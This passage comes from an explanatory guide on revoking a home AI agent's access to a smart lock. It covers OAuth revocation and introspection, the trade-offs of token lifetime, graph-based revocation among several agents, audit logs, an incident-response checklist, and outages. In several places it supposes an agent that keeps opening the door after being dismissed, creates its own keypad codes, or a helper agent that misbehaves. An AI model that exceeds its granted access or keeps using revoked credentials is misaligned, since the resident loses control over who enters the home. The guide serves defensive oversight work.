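In tests, the design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The tests didn't include a lock, and the safety proofs assume that every use of a resource passes through the broker. A keypad breaks that assumption because anyone who knows the code can enter it without contacting the broker. This is another reason not to let the agent create codes.

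### Ending a token early

A token with an expiry time stops working without any message to the lock, as long as the lock's clock is right. To revoke the token sooner, someone has to tell the service that issued it, and the revocation then has to reach whatever checks the token at the door.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how an agent's software can ask the authorization server to revoke a token. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. When a server supports both, revoking a refresh token should also revoke the access tokens from the same grant. Revoking only an access token may leave the refresh token working, and the agent could then immediately use it to get a new access token.

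The server reports success both when it has revoked the token and when the token it received was invalid, so software that sent a garbled copy would get a success message while the real token still worked. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the software must assume that the token still exists.

This request comes from the agent's own software, which is a poor arrangement when the resident distrusts the agent. The resident should be able to withdraw the grant from an account page that the agent can't use.

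Some access tokens contain everything a lock needs to check them, so a lock may keep accepting one after the server has revoked it. With other tokens, the lock's service has to check each request with the server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this. The service sends the token to the server, which returns whether the token is active.

The service may save the reply to avoid asking again, but a revoked token then keeps working until the saved reply expires. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can turn off saving. That seems right for a door the agent opens at most twice a week, since the extra checks add almost no load. A live check needs a connection, and if the connection fails, the lock's service should refuse the agent's token, provided the cleaner has another way in.

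Battery-powered locks may connect only now and then, and may need tokens that last longer. Tiloca, Palombini and colleagues (2025), in *Notification of Revoked Access Tokens* (RFC 9770), add revocation to ACE-OAuth, the version of OAuth for small devices:

1. The authorization server keeps a list of tokens that it has revoked but that haven't expired. The list contains a hash of each token, not the token itself.
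2. The lock subscribes to the part of the list that concerns it, or asks for it at intervals.
3. When one of the lock's stored tokens appears on the list, the lock must delete it.
4. The lock keeps the hash, so that the agent can't present the same token again.

An attacker on the network could block the notices, so the standard recommends that a lock also request the list regularly. If a lock relied on requests every 15 minutes, a revoked token could still open the door for up to 15 minutes, or longer if a request failed. More frequent requests would shorten this period but use more battery power.

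### Five-minute and 60-minute tokens

Suppose the lock checks tokens by itself and receives no revocation notices. The software holding the token runs on a computer in the home, so it can reach the lock without the internet but needs the internet to renew the token. If a token lasts *L* minutes and is *a* minutes old when the resident revokes the grant, it works for another *L* − *a* minutes. The exposure is at most *L* minutes, and averages *L*/2 if the revocation comes at a random moment.

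The table compares two token lifetimes for a visit from 10:00 to 12:00. The first token is issued at 10:00, and each new one is issued when the previous one expires.

| | 60-minute tokens | 5-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per visit | 2 | 24 |
| Renewals per visit | 1 | 23 |
| Renewals over 52 visits | 52 | 1,196 |
| Longest exposure after revocation | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average exposure after revocation | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
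| Resident revokes the grant at 10:22 | Token works until 11:00 | Token works until 10:25 |
| Internet fails at 10:32 | Token works until 11:00 | Token works until 10:35 |

The last two rows show the trade-off. An offline lock cannot distinguish a revoked grant from a broken connection, because new tokens stop arriving in both cases. If the internet fails at 10:32, the 60-minute token still opens the door when the cleaner returns from the bins at 10:50. But if the resident dismissed the agent at 10:22, the agent could still use that token to open the door at 10:50.

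The software should renew each token a little early, so it can retry if a renewal fails. Renewing the five-minute tokens one minute early would take 29 renewals per visit instead of 23. Alternatively, the software could request a token only when the cleaner asks to come in. It would need at most two tokens per visit, but a network failure at that moment would keep the cleaner out.

The server should also set every token to expire by noon. Otherwise, a 60-minute token issued at 11:40 could work until 12:40 on a lock that checked only the expiry time. A limit of two unlocks reduces the exposure further if the lock keeps the count itself.

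For this errand, five-minute tokens seem better because the cleaner's keypad code works without the internet. If a carer is visiting someone who can't get to the door, being locked out could be more dangerous than an hour of leftover access, so that household would need a reliable second way in before choosing short tokens.

### Revoking one link among several agents

The resident and their partner may each have an agent that uses the same helper to arrange visits. If the resident withdraws their own agent's permission to use the helper, it should still work for the partner.

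Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat this as a problem about a graph. Each delegation is a link from one party to another, and an agent keeps its authority while at least one unbroken path connects it to a trusted starting point, here one of the two adults. Revoking a link *e* in a graph *G* should remove exactly the agents whose every path used that link:

T(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

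Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have a path, and the backslash means "except". In the household, removing the link from the resident's agent to the helper leaves the partner's path intact, so T(*e*) is empty and the helper keeps working.

Two simpler methods get this wrong. One removes every agent below the broken link, which would cut off the partner too. Liu and colleagues replayed 320 withdrawals in which an agent had a second source of authority. Their method kept the agent every time, while the simpler method always removed it. The other simpler method removes agents only within one organization, so it missed the agents in other organizations in all 880 cases where they should also have lost access.

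When several permissions are revoked at once, the system has to remove all of those links before looking for surviving paths. If both adults withdraw their permission together and the system checks each link separately, it will find each time that the other link still supports the helper's access, and will revoke nothing. In randomly generated graphs, checking links separately left at least one agent with access it should have lost in about 21% of cases.

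VERA works out who should lose access but does not send revocations to services, so a service that hasn't received the revocation may still accept the agent. The calculation also assumes that either adult's permission is enough, so a household that required both adults to agree would need a different rule.

If the helper itself may have misbehaved, the resident should shut it out completely rather than revoke its access selectively, even though the partner loses the helper too. For one household agent with one helper, a broker that checks the original grant at every request is simpler. VERA would be more useful in an office building where several companies' agents share services.

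### A log that tells people and agents apart

After an unexplained unlock, the resident needs to know who caused it. Separate user entries on the lock provide part of the answer, and the broker's log can add the rest.

| Who opened the door | Entry in the lock's history | What the broker's log should add |
|---|---|---|
| Resident, from the lock's app | The resident's user | Nothing, because the request went around the broker |
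| Agent, for the cleaner | The agent's remote-only user | The agent, any helper, the token's identifier, the cleaner's sign-in, who approved and which rule applied |
| Cleaner, at the keypad | The cleaner's weekly user | The updated count of unlocks for the visit |

Each log entry should include the door, the time of the request, the broker's decision and the lock's reply. The log should include refusals too, because several refused requests for the garage are an early warning. Like the lock's own history, the log can't show who typed a code.

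The live check in RFC 7662 can provide some of these details. Its reply can include a token's subject, the software that requested it, its issue and expiry times, and a unique identifier. The log should store the identifier and never the token, because anyone who read a logged token could use it. The agent should not be able to edit the log. VERA publishes signed checkpoints containing the number of entries and a hash of the history, so a later copy with missing or altered entries will not match the checkpoint. A household broker could send a similar checkpoint to the resident's phone after each visit.

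The log reduces privacy, especially for the cleaner, who may not know that it exists. It records when the cleaner works, and the cleaning company could use that record in a dispute over pay. A burglar or a controlling partner could also misuse the log.

The revocation method also affects privacy. A live check reveals each use of the token to the authorization server. A lock that downloads a revocation list avoids this disclosure. Richer suggests giving each service a different, meaningless identifier for the same person. The lock maker might then see only "visitor 17", while the broker in the home keeps the name.

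A month seems a reasonable time to keep detailed log entries. It would cover a burglary discovered after a three-week holiday, which the ten-day history on Google's lock would not. The broker doesn't need to keep the doorbell pictures that the resident used to approve visits. The resident should tell the cleaner what the log contains and how long it is kept.

### After a suspected misuse

Suppose the resident finds an unlock at 10:40 that nobody can explain. A sensible order of steps is:

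1. Make sure everyone is safe. If a stranger may be inside, stay out and call the police.
2. Pause the broker and disable the agent's user on the lock. This stops new requests without waiting for tokens to expire, provided that the change reaches the lock.
3. Copy the lock's history and the broker's log before changing anything else.
4. Revoke the agent's refresh token and every access token, including any helper's. If the agent ever had the account password, change it and sign out all devices.
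5. Cancel queued unlocks and any automations that the agent wrote.
6. Delete unknown codes and users, and change every code that the agent has seen. Check the result at the lock.
7. Look at the list of codes and users again the next day, in case a delayed request has added one.
8. Find the cause before making a new grant.

Revoking tokens comes before deleting codes because an agent with a working token could create new codes while the resident deletes old ones. Pausing the broker comes before copying the logs because another physical entry would be worse than a lost record.

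Revoking tokens may not be enough if someone has taken over the agent's software. Tiloca and colleagues recommend also revoking a compromised device's public key and removing its registration so that the server stops issuing it tokens. The resident can do much the same by removing the agent's software from the list of connected applications.

A workplace may need to revoke access faster and more broadly. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that would revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. That request would also sign the user out of legitimate applications, and door codes would still need to be revoked separately. The proposal is a draft, and its February version expired in August.

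### When the cloud, an update or the power fails

A cloud failure can block revocation as well as entry. On 30 May 2025, Hospitable (2025), a company that makes software for holiday lets, reported an outage at the lock maker Schlage. It warned customers that remote unlocking, PIN codes and the synchronization of access codes could fail, and that some accounts could disconnect because their tokens failed to refresh. During the outage, a host might have been unable to remove a former guest's code. Hospitable reported within hours that synchronization was back to normal.

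Other outages have lasted longer. Pingoru's *Smart lock incident* (2025), an entry on an outage-tracking site, records 46 hours of failures in remote control of one company's locks. The failures began at 7:56 a.m. New York time on a Tuesday in February, so they would have covered the cleaner's whole visit. Pingoru's *Smart lock incident* (2026) records another failure, in April, that lasted more than ten hours. The locks still worked, and the company told users to control them by Bluetooth, but the app could show the wrong lock status, which would also mislead an agent that relied on it.

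A bad update can do more lasting damage. In August 2017, the lock maker LockState sent one of its models software meant for another. According to CE Pro's *Failed Firmware Update Takes Down 500 LockState Smart Locks* (2017), the affected locks could no longer lock or receive updates, so the company couldn't repair them remotely. Threatpost reports that more than 500 customers had to return their locks for repair or request replacements.

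Graham Cluley's *Hundreds of ‘smart’ locks bricked by flubbed remote update* describes the failure differently, saying that keypad codes stopped working but mechanical keys still opened the doors. Airbnb hosts had to get keys to their guests. LockState counted about 200 affected Airbnb customers, but Airbnb told Gizmodo that fewer than five hosts had contacted it, so the number of people locked out is unknown.

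Security updates are still worth installing, but given these risks it makes sense to keep a mechanical key outside the home, with a neighbour or in a key box with a code that the agent has never seen. If the lock lets the owner choose when to install an update, the best time is when someone is home and has the key.

The effect of a power cut depends on the lock. A battery-powered lock can keep working while the router is off, but a cloud-based agent can't reach it. A mains-powered lock needs a rule for what happens when the power fails. Security researcher Troy Hunt wants a home lock to have mains power, stay locked in a power cut, work without the cloud, and open by hand from the inside in a fire (*Weekly Update 518*, 2026). A lock that stays shut without power keeps out strangers, but also the cleaner, unless there is a key or a backup supply. Hunt planned to try this on the laundry door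 first, where a failure would do little harm.

### Rehearsing revocation

Komando (2026), in *The power went out. Does your smart garage door open?*, recommends a ten-minute test of smart locks and garage doors before a storm. A household with an agent should test revocation in the same session, using a temporary grant and a temporary code. This is safest with the door open and someone inside, so that a mistake can't lock anyone out.

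| Test | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| Revoke the grant, then ask the agent and any helper to unlock the door | The broker refuses both |
| Schedule an unlock, then revoke the grant before it is due | The door stays locked |
| Delete the temporary code and type it at the keypad | The lock refuses it |
| Disconnect the lock from the internet, then delete another temporary code in the app | The code may still work, so note when it stops |
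| Turn off the router and, for a mains-powered lock, its power | The key opens the door from outside and the handle opens it from inside |

For each revocation, the resident should note the time between tapping "delete" and the first refusal at the door. If the app reports success after two seconds but the keypad accepts the code for another 20 minutes, the real exposure is 20 minutes.

Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests of access control examine which unauthorized actions remain possible, as well as what the agent did. If an agent makes no request after losing its grant, the resident doesn't know whether a request would fail, so the resident has to make the agent try one. This test is worth repeating after each lock update and whenever the household changes cleaners or agents.
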